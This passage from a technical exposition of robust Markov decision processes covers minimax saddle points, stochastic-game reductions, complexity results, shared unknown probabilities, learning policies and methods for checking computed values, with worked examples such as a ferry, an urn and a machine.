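$L_s$ is linear in the policy's action probabilities and in the transition probabilities when the other is held fixed. Sion's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's, therefore applies whenever the adversary's set for the state is closed and convex. The max-min and the min-max of $L_s$ are then equal in every state, whatever $v$ is.

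From there, the argument runs as follows:

1. The max-min of one step, used as an update rule, has a unique solution $v^*$, by the same convergence argument as before. Since the min-max is equal to it for every $v$, it has the same solution.
2. In each state, let the decision maker pick the mix of actions that solves the max-min under $v^*$. Every step is then worth at least $v^*(s)$, whatever the adversary does. Chaining the steps together shows that the whole policy is worth at least $v^*(s)$ too.
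3. In each state, let the adversary pick the probabilities that solve the min-max under $v^*$. Every step is then worth at most $v^*(s)$, whatever the decision maker does, and so is every policy.

Step 3 requires s-rectangularity because the adversary can combine its picks from different states only if the set is independent across states. Together, the policy and the probabilities form a saddle point, and no policy that uses the past can beat the stationary one. Robust value iteration and robust policy iteration still work for s-rectangular sets, but each round requires solving a small game in every state. Ho and colleagues reduce these games to simpler projection problems, which look for the admissible probabilities closest to the estimate. Their method is several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

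Step 1 depends on convexity. Suppose $p$ can only be 0.2 or 0.9. The even mix still guarantees 0.5, but if the adversary commits first, the decision maker can now get at least 0.8, so the order of moves matters again.

Memory can then be valuable. Suppose someone offers the bet every period, with a discount factor of 0.9, and $p$ is permanently 0 or permanently 1. A stationary policy can guarantee only 0.5 per period, or 5 in total. A decision maker with a memory can choose the first action by tossing a coin, learn $p$ from the result, and win every time from then on, for a total of $0.5 + 9 = 9.5$. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the adversary would set it to 0.5, and learning $p$ would not help because both actions would win equally often.

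Interval MDPs don't need convexity. If the failure probability without maintenance were either 0.1 or 0.3, with nothing in between, the best guarantee would still be 69.2. The adversary's worst response to each action doesn't depend on how often the owner takes the other one, so the adversary loses nothing by moving first.

### Turning the problem into a stochastic game

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced *stochastic games*, in which two players' choices together determine the payoffs and the chances of moving to each next state. Twenty years later, Satia and Lave noticed that their own problem resembled these games. Making the connection precise lets researchers apply theorems about games to that problem.

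An interval MDP corresponds to a *turn-based* game, in which only one player moves in each state. In the machine example, the owner moves in the states "working" and "broken". The adversary moves in three new states, one for each combination of state and action: working and unmaintained, working and maintained, and broken with the crew at work. If the owner chooses maintenance, the game goes to "working and maintained" with certainty, the adversary picks a failure probability, and chance decides whether the machine works in the next period. One period of the MDP takes two moves in the game, so each move has a discount factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$.

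The adversary needs only the vertices of its set as moves, so it has two in each of its states here. When actions have many outcomes, there can be too many vertices to list. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, run the algorithm for the game without building the game. Whenever the algorithm needs the adversary's best move, they compute it directly from the description of the set. Their program solves models with a million states in under a minute.

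A player in a stochastic game may remember the past and randomise, whereas the adversary in a robust MDP usually commits to one set of probabilities. Grand-Clément explains that this difference doesn't matter for discounted rewards, because both players in the turn-based game have optimal strategies that are stationary and deterministic.

When the same unknown affects several actions in a state, the corresponding game has simultaneous moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. Neither player knows what the other will do, so a player may have to randomise. Shapley's original games also had simultaneous moves.

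### Why the usual linear program fails

For an ordinary MDP, a single linear program finds the best values. It minimises the sum of the values $v(s)$, subject to each $v(s)$ being at least as large as the one-step value of every action in state $s$. This gives one linear inequality for each action in each state.

With an adversary, $v(s)$ must be at least the worst-case one-step value of every action. For each action, this holds if $v(s)$ is at least the one-step value under some admissible choice of probabilities, so the program would have to express "at least one of these inequalities holds". Maximising the sum instead, with $v(s)$ at most the best worst-case value, creates the same difficulty for the actions, because $v(s)$ then only has to be at most the worst-case value of one action.

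Linear programs cannot express such conditions, because the point halfway between two solutions of a linear program is always a solution too. Suppose a junction's value must not exceed the larger of two roads' values. A junction worth 1 satisfies this rule if the roads are worth 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. Halfway between these solutions, the junction is still worth 1 but both roads are worth 1/2, which breaks the rule.

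The obstacle disappears when both players want the same thing. Suilen, Badings and colleagues note that the optimistic problem, in which the probabilities favour the decision maker, has a linear program of manageable size. The problem of finding the worst case of a fixed policy also has one, because the decision maker has nothing left to choose.

Grand-Clément describes an exact linear program for the full max-min problem, with a separate copy of the variables for every deterministic policy. He considers it impractical, since two actions in each of 20 states already require over a million copies. Zhong and Ye (2026) found a much smaller program in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Robust policy iteration needs only a limited number of rounds if the discount factor is fixed, and they write the evaluations and improvements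 of all those rounds into one program. Solving it has the same effect as running the whole algorithm. The program's solutions give the best worst-case values and every optimal stationary policy, including randomised ones.

Their construction needs independence between actions as well as states. Without it, an optimal policy may contain irrational probabilities, which no linear program with rational data can produce. A version of Grand-Clément's example is a game with two doors. Each period, the decision maker tries one door. The first opens with probability $p$ and gives a reward of 1, and the second opens with probability $1-p$ and gives a reward of 2. The game continues until a door opens, with a discount factor of 1/2 per period. The adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1.

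If the decision maker tries the first door with probability $x$ in each period, the value of the game is

$$\frac{2\,[xp + 2(1-x)(1-p)]}{1 + xp + (1-x)(1-p)}.$$

The worst $p$ is 0 or 1, which gives $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ or $2x/(1+x)$. The guarantee is highest where these are equal, which happens when $x^2 + 2x - 2 = 0$. The only solution between 0 and 1 is $x = \sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.732$, with a guarantee of about 0.845. If the game ended after one attempt, the best $x$ would be 2/3. Repetition puts $x$ in the denominator as well as the numerator, which turns a linear equation into a quadratic one. Rounding $x$ to 0.732 loses almost nothing in practice, but the exact value is irrational, so no algorithm can output it as a fraction.

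### How hard the exact problem is

Value iteration can easily get within a fixed error of the best guarantee. Whether that guarantee can be computed exactly and quickly is a harder mathematical question, and researchers answered much of it for interval MDPs in 2026.

Researchers look for *strongly polynomial* algorithms, in which the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons grows at most like a power of the model's size, however many digits the probabilities have. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration has this property for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. In January 2026, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved it for robust policy iteration when all the outcomes of an action have intervals of the same half-width around their estimates, as Hoeffding intervals from one batch of trials do. Because the adversary has infinitely many choices, the team could not simply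 count them. They tracked how much probability the adversary still had to shift between outcomes and showed that this quantity can change its order of magnitude only a limited number of times.

In May, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues extended the result to limits on the total error. They also proved that the decision maker's side of policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any closed and bounded set of probabilities that is independent across state-action pairs, provided that some other procedure supplies the worst case of each fixed policy. The remaining difficulty depends on the adversary's problem, which they prove is hard for some other ways of measuring error.

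General intervals followed in October. Zhong and Ye proved the result for any lower and upper bounds, which covers the uneven intervals that come from the Clopper-Pearson method or from an expert. For a model with $S$ states and $A$ state-action pairs, their bound on the number of operations is proportional to

$$(A - S + 1)\,\big[(1+G)(S^3 + C_{\text{in}}) + C_{\text{out}}\big].$$

Here $S^3$ is the time needed to solve the linear equations for one policy and one choice of probabilities, and $G$ controls how many times the adversary revises its choice during one evaluation. $C_{\text{in}}$ is the time needed to find the worst probabilities for one action in each state, and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the time needed to find them for all actions. For intervals, the sorting procedure keeps both small. If the adversary's set may have arbitrary linear constraints, a strongly polynomial algorithm would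 also solve every linear program in strongly polynomial time. Whether that is possible was still an open question when Zhong and Ye wrote.

All of these results assume a fixed discount factor. The bounds get worse as it approaches 1, and if it may be arbitrarily close to 1, even ordinary policy iteration can need exponentially many rounds. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that a fast algorithm for every discount factor would also solve *parity games*, in which two players push a token around a graph forever and the numbers it passes infinitely often decide the winner. Zhong and Ye call finding a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games a longstanding open problem.

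The same work on bisimulation metrics shows that deciding whether some policy can guarantee a given value is in the class NP when the adversary's choices are independent across state-action pairs. Roughly, this means that a good enough policy, once found, can be checked quickly. When actions within a state share unknowns, the best policy may have irrational probabilities, which makes it harder to write down. The problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long running time.

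### Rewards without discounting

Some planners care about the long-run average reward per period, without discounting. In the worst case, the machine works four sevenths of the time without maintenance and five sixths of the time with it. The average rewards are 5.7 and 6.7, so maintenance is again the better policy.

Maintenance is also the best policy for the machine at every discount factor above 5/7. This makes it *Blackwell optimal*, meaning best for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. An owner patient enough to have a discount factor above 5/7 therefore doesn't need to choose an exact value.

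In any interval MDP, some deterministic stationary policy has the best worst-case average. This follows from a theorem about turn-based games with finitely many moves, where the adversary's moves are the vertices of its sets of allowed probabilities. With infinitely many moves and no discounting, the adversary may have no best choice. Meggendorfer and colleagues give an example of a process that in each period reaches a goal with probability $p$, reaches a dead end with probability $p^2$, and otherwise tries again. For $p > 0$, the chance of ever reaching the goal is $1/(1+p)$, which approaches 1 as $p$ shrinks, but at $p = 0$ the chance is 0 because the process never leaves its starting state. A player who wanted to reach the goal could therefore always do slightly better with a smaller positive $p$.

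A fast exact algorithm is harder to find here than in the discounted case. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves that computing the best worst-case average or undiscounted total is at least as hard as solving *simple stochastic games*. In these turn-based games, one player tries to reach a target, the other tries to prevent it, and the question is whether the chance of success exceeds one half. As of October 2026, nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

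When actions within a state share unknowns, the average-reward problem may have no optimal policy, and where one exists, it may have to depend on past states and actions, according to *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025). *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that policies within a small margin of Blackwell optimality always exist when state-action pairs are independent, but that even these near-optimal policies may have to depend on the full history when actions share unknowns.

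Mertens and Neyman's theorem on simultaneous-move games does not carry over directly to robust MDPs. It shows that such games have a value for average rewards when they have finitely many states and actions, so in the limit it makes no difference which player commits first. But the players may need strategies that react to each other's past moves, and Grand-Clément points out that the adversary in a robust MDP commits to its probabilities once and cannot react.

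## When one unknown probability governs several events

In an interval MDP, the adversary sets the probabilities separately for each action in each state. But many real unknowns are shared across states and actions. For example, if a ferry sails on any given day with an unknown probability $p$, the adversary must pick a single $p$ for both the trip out and the trip back.

When the same $p$ comes up more than once on one path, its worst value can lie strictly inside the interval. If it comes up only on different branches, one of the endpoints is always a worst value, but the adversary must choose it by considering all the states that share $p$ together.

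### The same probability twice on one path

Suppose a traveller wants to spend one night on an island. The ferry sails on any day with probability $p$, independently of other days, and the traveller knows only that $p$ lies in [0.2, 0.7]. The plan pays 1 unless the ferry takes the traveller out and then fails to sail the next day. Its expected value is

$$V(p) = 1 - p(1-p).$$

The ends of the interval give 0.84 and 0.79, but the minimum is 0.75, at $p = 0.5$. An unreliable ferry seldom takes the traveller out, and a reliable one usually brings the traveller back, so a ferry that sails half the time does the most harm. An analyst who tried only the ends would wrongly report 0.79 as the minimum.

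The earlier proof that it is enough to check the ends of the intervals changed the probabilities out of one state while keeping all the others fixed. That is impossible here, because raising $p$ on the mainland also raises it on the island. If the island had its own probability $q$ in the same interval, the value would be $1 - p(1-q)$, and the adversary would choose $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$. This gives 0.44, the worst-case value in an interval MDP. It is a valid lower bound, but it is 0.31 below the true worst case. It would be exact if the ferry's reliability could change overnight.

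A deadline can have the same effect even when only one state is uncertain. Suppose a working pump breaks down before the next day with probability $p$, a crew always repairs a broken pump within a day, and the owner needs the pump only on the day after tomorrow. The pump will be broken that day only if it survives the first night and fails on the second, so the value is again $1 - p(1-p)$.

The probability of a path is the product of the transition probabilities along it, so if a path passes through the same state three times, the same $p$ can appear three times in the product. As Grand-Clément notes, the expected reward over a fixed number of periods is therefore a polynomial in the probabilities, and a polynomial can have its minimum anywhere in the interval. With an infinite horizon and a stationary policy, the future looks the same at every return to a state, which is why the value was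 a simple ratio. With a deadline, the future is shorter at each return, so for planning, the working pump today and the working pump tomorrow are two different states that share one unknown probability.

An infinite horizon does not help if several states share the unknown. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process moves between two states. From either of them, it goes to the first with probability $\lambda$ and to the second otherwise, and the decision maker earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. Suppose $\lambda$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the process starts in the first state, and the discount factor is 0.9. If $\lambda$ is fixed forever, the value is

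$$\lambda + 9\left[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2\right],$$

which is lowest at $\lambda \approx 0.47$, where it is 4.99. If the adversary may choose a new $\lambda$ every period, it can send the process to the other state each time, and the value falls to 0. In an interval MDP, by contrast, a fixed adversary and a time-varying one do equal harm to a stationary policy.

### The same probability on different branches

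If no path uses the same unknown twice, the probability of each path contains each unknown at most once, even if different branches share an unknown. The expected value is therefore linear in each unknown when the others are fixed. The adversary can move the unknowns to endpoints of their intervals one at a time without raising the expected value, so some combination of endpoints is a worst case.

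With $n$ shared unknowns there are $2^n$ combinations of low and high values. An interval MDP can have just as many, but its adversary can find the worst one by working state by state. When an unknown is shared, a low $p$ may hurt the decision maker on one branch and help on another, so the adversary cannot determine the worst value of $p$ from any single branch.

Fargier and colleagues prove that evaluating even a single policy is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class NP. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of $m$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_3$ or $x_4$". A clause holds if at least one of its three parts does, and the goal is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold.

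They turn a puzzle into a lottery as follows:

1. Chance picks one of the $m$ clauses, each with probability $1/m$.
2. Chance settles the clause's three variables one after another, making $x_i$ true with probability $p_i$. The adversary can set $p_i$ anywhere from 0 to 1, but it must be the same wherever $x_i$ appears.
3. The decision maker receives 1 if the clause turns out false, and nothing otherwise.

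For the two clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_4$", the expected value is

$$\tfrac12 (1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3) + \tfrac12\, p_1 p_2 (1-p_4).$$

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the adversary can set $p_i = 1$ where $x_i$ is true and $p_i = 0$ where it is false, which makes the value 0. Conversely, if the adversary can bring the value down to 0, every product in the sum is 0. Each product then contains a factor of 0, so each clause has a part that is certain to hold. Making $x_i$ true where $p_i = 1$ and false where $p_i = 0$ therefore satisfies every clause, whatever the remaining variables are. So the worst-case value is 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The lottery has only seven chance events per clause and one at the start, so writing it down takes little time.

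The lottery also shows how much the shared unknowns matter. When every $p_i$ is at an end of its interval, the lottery's value is the fraction of clauses that fail, which is at least $1/m$ if the puzzle has no solution. An analyst who gave every clause its own copy of each $p_i$ would compute 0 for every puzzle, even one with no solution.

Other kinds of link are just as hard to handle. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors about a walker on a network of $n$ towns. The adversary chooses the probability that the walker takes each road, and the decision maker earns 1 for every visit to the home town, where the walk starts. The only link between states is that, for each town, the probabilities of moving there from every town, including itself, must add up to one.

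Because of this link, the walker visits all the towns on the route equally often in the long run, so a trip back home takes at most $n$ steps on average. For a given average, discounting makes trips of varying length worth more to the decision maker than trips of equal length, because an early visit gains more than a late one loses. The adversary therefore does best if every trip takes exactly $n$ steps, which gives a value of $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It can achieve this only if the roads contain a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour that passes through every town once and returns home. Choosing roads at random does not help the adversary, because any admissible set of probabilities is a mixture of fixed routes, each of which would have to be a full tour. With ten towns and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case value is 1.54 if a tour exists and higher if none does. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

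### A coin toss before the urn

When branches share an unknown probability, planning every choice in advance can lead to different decisions from choosing step by step. Fargier and colleagues show this by adding a fair coin toss to Ellsberg's urn, in which one third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The decision maker bets on red or black after heads, and on red or yellow after tails. A winning bet pays 1 on black or yellow and slightly less, $1-\varepsilon$, on red.

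The usual method is to work backwards from the last decision. After heads, black guarantees nothing, because the urn may contain no black balls, while red guarantees $(1-\varepsilon)/3$. After tails, red beats yellow for the same reason. This method therefore selects red in both cases, which guarantees $(1-\varepsilon)/3$.

The next table compares all four plans for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where $b$ is the share of black balls, from 0 to 2/3.

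| After heads | After tails | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Black | Yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | Red | $0.15 + b/2$ | 0.15 |
| Red | Yellow | $0.15 + (2/3-b)/2$ | 0.15 |

Committing in advance to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, because each black ball fewer means one more yellow ball. The advantage is small here only because red pays almost as much as the other colours. If red paid 0.1, working backwards would guarantee only 1/30, while the committed plan would still guarantee 1/3.

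Working backwards lets the adversary remove the black balls after heads and the yellow balls after tails, although there is only one urn and its contents do not change. If someone could refill the urn after seeing the coin, 0.30 would be the right answer. Fargier and colleagues show that working backwards is valid whenever the adversary can choose the probabilities at each chance event separately.

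In decision theory, a *resolute* person fixes a whole plan and sticks to it, while a *consequentialist* chooses at each point by looking only at what can still happen. The two approaches lead to the same choices for someone who maximises expected value under a single set of probabilities. They can conflict under the max-min rule, and theorists disagree about which is right.

The case for commitment is strong in this example. Always betting on red is worth 0.30 and the committed plan is worth 1/3, whatever the mix, so the step-by-step player ends up with a plan that is worse for every possible urn. Before the toss, this player should be willing to pay up to 1/30 to hand someone a sealed instruction to place the committed plan's bets instead.

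Once the coin lands heads, however, betting on black has a worst-case value of 0, while betting on red has a worst-case value of 0.30. Under the same rule that favored the plan, the player should now abandon it and bet on red. A resolute player still has to bet on black for the sake of a tails result that did not happen.

Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, favor step-by-step choice. They argue that a resolute player's choices at a later point do not reveal what the player prefers there, which makes preferences hard to measure. Resolute choice also requires comparing all plans at the outset, which is too much work for a player with limited resources. They acknowledge that step-by-step choice can miss a better plan. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, a step-by-step player discards, at two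 later points, the actions that make up a plan that was better at the outset.

The committed plan solves the max-min problem as posed here, because the decision maker chooses a policy before anything happens. That assumption is realistic for a hospital protocol or a company's pricing rule, which other people carry out many times, after both heads and tails. A person who cannot commit to a plan in advance should expect only the step-by-step value.

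In an interval MDP this conflict does not arise, because some policy has the best worst case from every state at once. With shared unknowns there may be no such policy. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible starting points and one decision. At the first, the player's best action earns $1-p$. At the second, the player can take 0 or accept a gamble worth $2p-1$, and the same $p$, anywhere from 0 to 1, governs both. A player who is certain to start at the second point should refuse the gamble, which could lose 1. If a fair coin decides the starting point, the player should accept the gamble half the time, because the expected value is then

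$$\tfrac12\left[(1-p) + \tfrac12(2p-1)\right] = \tfrac14$$

for every $p$, while always refusing guarantees 0. The gamble does well exactly when the other starting point does badly.

### Learning a fixed probability

If an unknown probability never changes, past outcomes are evidence about it. A stationary policy ignores this evidence, and whether it performs worse as a result depends on which values the adversary may choose.

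The repeated bet with $p$ permanently 0 or permanently 1 showed that memory can pay. In Grand-Clément's version, the player decides only every second period. The first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. The good state pays 1, the bad one pays nothing, and both lead back to the decision. At a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin every time is worth 2.37. Tossing it once, then keeping the action if it worked and switching if it failed, is worth

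$$0.9\left(\frac12 + \frac{0.9^2}{1-0.9^2}\right) \approx 4.29.$$

Someone who knew $p$ from the start would earn 4.74, so not knowing it costs only half of the first prize.

Noisier evidence helps less. If $p$ is either 0.2 or 0.8, the same rule settles on the better action with probability 0.8, so it wins 68% of the time after that. It guarantees 3.06, compared with 2.37 for the coin and 3.79 for a player who knows $p$. A player who kept updating after the first result could do better.

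As in the repeated bet, learning doesn't help if $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, because the adversary picks 0.5. It also doesn't help if $p$ must be 0 or 1 but may change on every visit, because past results are then no guide to the next one.

More generally, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the player needs no memory if a player restricted to stationary policies can guarantee as much by committing first as by committing second.

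Allowing every value in the interval does not always make the two orders equal. Consider a lamp that shows red each day with probability $p$ and green otherwise, whatever it showed before. A player sees today's colour and bets on tomorrow's. A bet on "same" loses 1 if the colour changes and nothing if it stays. A bet on "different" wins 1 if the colour changes and loses 1 if it stays. The lamp starts out red, and $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. This is a two-state example of Grand-Clément's, retold with a lamp.

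The best stationary policy bets on "same" two thirds of the time. It loses 1/3 a day on average for every $p$, for a total of −3.33 at a discount factor of 0.9. A player who knew $p$ would lose at most 1/9 a day in the long run, so learning about $p$ could help. Grand-Clément's learning policy bets like the stationary one for the first two days. If the lamp is red on the second day, it treats red as the usual colour from then on, betting on "same" when the lamp is red and on "different" when it is green. If the lamp is green that day, it does the reverse. The average loss on later days is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, where one day's colour does not help predict later ones. The worst-case total is then −2.66, so learning improves on the best stationary policy even when the adversary may choose any $p$ in the interval.

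Policies that depend on the history can be cumbersome, since the decision maker may have to keep track of everything that has happened. Grand-Clément points out that the decision maker can come as close as desired to the best guarantee by using the full history for a limited time and a fixed rule afterwards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, all rewards after the first 66 periods are worth less than 0.01 in total. Coming closer to the best guarantee requires using the full history for longer.

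### Planning with shared unknowns

The simplest remedy is a *relaxation*, which lets the shared probability take a different value in each event. Ignoring a link always gives a valid lower bound. Schnitzer and colleagues first tighten the intervals, which can raise the bound.

A lower bound that is too low can still lead to the wrong choice. If staying at home is worth 0.6 and the relaxed analysis values the ferry trip at 0.44, the decision maker stays at home, although the trip's true worst case is 0.75. An easy check for a given policy is whether the relaxed adversary chooses the same value for every copy of the unknown probability. If so, the original adversary could have made the same choice, and the relaxed value is exact. This happens, for example, when one unknown failure rate applies to a machine in several locations and a breakdown lowers the policy's value in all of them.

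When the copies disagree, an analyst with few shared unknowns can search for the true worst case. If no path uses an unknown twice, checking every combination of interval endpoints is enough. That takes two evaluations for one unknown and about a million for 20. If a path does repeat an unknown, the search must also cover the inside of the interval, and checking a grid of trial values doesn't guarantee that no worse value lies between them.

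*Branch and bound* cuts the interval into pieces and computes the relaxed value on each, which is a floor on the worst case within that piece. The policy's value at any single $p$ is a ceiling on the worst case over the whole interval, so the analyst can discard every piece whose floor is above the lowest ceiling found so far and cut the remaining pieces more finely. For the ferry, ten pieces of width 0.05 put the worst case between 0.725 and 0.75, and four of them can be discarded. Pieces of width 0.01 raise the floor to 0.745. With several unknowns, the pieces become boxes, and cutting each of six intervals into ten pieces makes a million boxes.

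Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one. Fargier and colleagues work backwards through the tree, but at each point they keep every plan that is not *dominated*, meaning that no other plan is at least as good for all admissible probabilities and better for some. They then compute the worst case of each remaining plan. In the coin-and-urn problem, neither bet dominates the other after the toss, so they keep all four combinations until they get back to the start. At that point, the combination of black and yellow dominates red and red, and the best policy is whichever of the three remaining plans has the best worst case.

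In trees with ten levels, the average number of surviving plans rose from three at an interval width of 0.01 to more than 300 at a width of 0.5. A tree of this size has 2,047 nodes, and solving one with 11 random variables took nearly seven minutes even at the narrower width. When the adversary could choose separately at every chance event, working backwards solved trees with about three million nodes in roughly a minute. The tests of the harder trees also left out the constraints that make one probability equal at several points. Such a constraint can multiply two unknowns together, which the linear-programming software could not safely handle, so the run times are of little use for predicting performance on problems like the urn.

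Another approach is to restrict how events share unknown probabilities so that planning stays easy. In a *factor set*, each action in each state mixes the same few unknown distributions over the next state, called factors, in known proportions. The adversary chooses each factor independently. Goh and coauthors used such sets to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

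Factor sets are easy to solve if rewards do not depend on the next state. Every action that uses a factor then benefits when the factor leads to more valuable states, so the adversary can pick the worst version of each factor once and use it everywhere. For the same reason, a set with independent choices gives the same values, so factor sets offer little here.

If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluation is NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément, who found the proof with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows that evaluation is at least as hard as finding the size of the largest group of mutual friends in a network, which is NP-hard. Suppose one member of a club visits each day, drawn from an unknown distribution that never changes, and the decision maker earns 1 whenever two successive visitors are not friends or are the same person. The adversary does best by drawing evenly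 from the largest group of mutual friends. If the group has $k$ members, the decision maker then earns 1 only when the same person visits twice in a row, which happens with probability $1/k$. We can therefore calculate the size of the largest group from the worst-case value. Each member of the group has probability $1/k$, so this worst case is also far from the ends of the intervals.

*Budget-limited* sets restrict how often the adversary may depart from the best estimates. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, it may do so at most $k$ times on any path. Suppose a contractor must pass three inspections, each with an estimated probability of 0.9, and the adversary can lower that probability to 0.6. With no limit, the chance of passing all three could be as low as 0.216. With a budget of one departure, it is at least $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.486$.

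The planner can solve such a model by adding the number of departures so far to the state, which makes $k+1$ copies of every state. The method assumes the decision maker knows this number, but in practice a person sees only whether the contractor passed, and a failed inspection does not prove that the probability was 0.6 that day. A budget also suits occasional disturbances, such as storms, better than it suits a constant unknown probability, for which the estimate is wrong either every time or never.

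Finally, the planner can replace the uncertainty set with a short list of scenarios, each of which gives a value to every probability. The list can represent any kind of sharing, because each scenario sets all the probabilities together. Evaluating a stationary policy takes only one ordinary calculation per scenario, but finding the best policy is NP-hard even with two scenarios. Policies can also tie. If one policy earns 1 in both scenarios and another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second, both have a worst case of 1, though the second is clearly better. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total across scenarios avoids picking the worse one.

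More seriously, the guarantee covers only the listed scenarios. Listing just the ends of the ferry's interval gives 0.79 instead of 0.75. The gap can be much larger for policies that learn. If a planner listed only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ in the two-action example, the learning policy would appear to guarantee 4.29, but it earns only 2.37 at $p = 0.5$.

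## Checking the computed answer

A planning program can return a wrong policy or value because of a bug, a mistyped interval or a calculation that stopped too early. Two further calculations bound the error, and neither depends on how the program found its answer.

### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose a program proposes a policy $\hat\pi$ and a list of worst-case probabilities $\hat P$. Start by fixing the policy and computing the adversary's best response to it. The result is a value that the policy guarantees, so the best possible guarantee is at least as high. Then fix the probabilities and find the best policy against them, which is an ordinary MDP. No policy can guarantee more than this second value, because the adversary could always choose $\hat P$. Together,

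$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\hat\pi,P) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} R(\pi,P) \;\le\; \max_\pi R(\pi,\hat P).$$

No other policy can raise the guarantee by more than the gap between the outer numbers. This includes policies with memory, because a stationary policy is best once the probabilities are known.

Here are three proposals for the machine that the owner can maintain, starting from the working state.

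| Proposed policy | Proposed probabilities | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | failure 0.3 without maintenance, 0.08 with it; repair 0.4 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Run without maintenance | the same | 63.0 | 69.2 |
| Maintain | interval midpoints | 69.2 | 78.0 |

The first proposal has a gap of zero, so maintenance is the max-min policy. The third proposal's policy is just as good, and its gap comes entirely from the probabilities. An analyst can therefore improve the policy and the probabilities separately, keeping the highest floor and the lowest ceiling found so far.

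Grand-Clément proves that the gap can close completely only if the problem has a saddle point. A gap that stays open may therefore come from the problem itself, as in the two-action bet where $p$ could only be 0.2 or 0.9. If several events share an unknown, the analyst can take the floor from the relaxed problem but must compute the ceiling from probabilities consistent with that shared unknown.

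With discounting, checking proposed values doesn't require a solver. Raising the values fed into the robust value iteration update never lowers its results. So if one update lowers none of the proposed values, further updates can't lower them either, and because those updates converge to the true values, the proposed values are lower bounds. By the same reasoning, if one update raises none of them, they are upper bounds. For the machine, one update turns 69 when working and 54 when broken into 69.02 and 54, and turns 70 and 55 into 69.92 and 54.9. The true value is between 69 and 70 when the machine is working and between 54 and 55 when it is broken.

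### Why a program can stop too soon

Many programs stop value iteration when a round barely changes the values. With discounting this is safe because, by the earlier limit, the error is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ when the largest change is $\delta$. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the formula gives no limit.

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example that works like a board game. A token starts in the middle of a row of 21 squares. From the middle, it moves left or right with equal probability. From any other square, it moves one square further out with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the middle. The game ends when the token reaches either end of the row. By symmetry, the chance of finishing on the left is 1/2.

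After $k$ rounds, value iteration started from 0 gives the chance of finishing on the left within $k$ moves. That chance is zero until the tenth move, when it becomes 1/1024, or about 0.00098. Haddad and Monmege ran the example in PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, and set it to stop once no value changed by more than 0.001. It stopped after 10 rounds and returned 0.00098. When the limit applied to the change relative to the current value, it stopped after 780 rounds and returned 0.198. PRISM reported convergence in both cases. The game lasts 1,534 moves on average, so a typical early round adds only about 0.0003, but thousands of such rounds follow.

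In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tried three programs on this kind of example, and all three failed. On a model with 41 states, where the correct answer was 0.5, PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC returned 0.

Errors are usually smaller on ordinary models. Baier and colleagues also checked PRISM on 294 benchmark problems with a tolerance of one millionth. The error exceeded the tolerance in 67 of them, but exceeded 0.001 in only two. The largest error was in an expected number of steps, which PRISM computed as 3,266.9987 instead of 3,267. Large errors can still occur outside contrived examples. For a simplified model of an error handler, value iteration gave a probability of 0.329, while a sounder method gave 0.687.

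### Closing in from both sides

That sounder method is *interval iteration*, which Haddad and Monmege introduced for the probability of reaching a target. It updates two sets of values in every round. The lower set starts at 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, and the upper set starts at 0 on the dead ends and 1 everywhere else. After $k$ rounds, the lower value is the chance of having reached the target within $k$ moves, and the upper value is the chance of not having reached a dead end by then. The program stops when the two are close enough. For the row of 21 squares, this took 10,548 rounds and put the answer between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

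The method comes with a bound on the number of rounds. Suppose that from every state, whatever the player does, there is some way for the process to finish within $I$ moves, and let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability. Then each block of $I$ moves finishes the process with probability at least $\eta^I$, so after $nI$ rounds the gap is at most

$$(1-\eta^I)^n.$$

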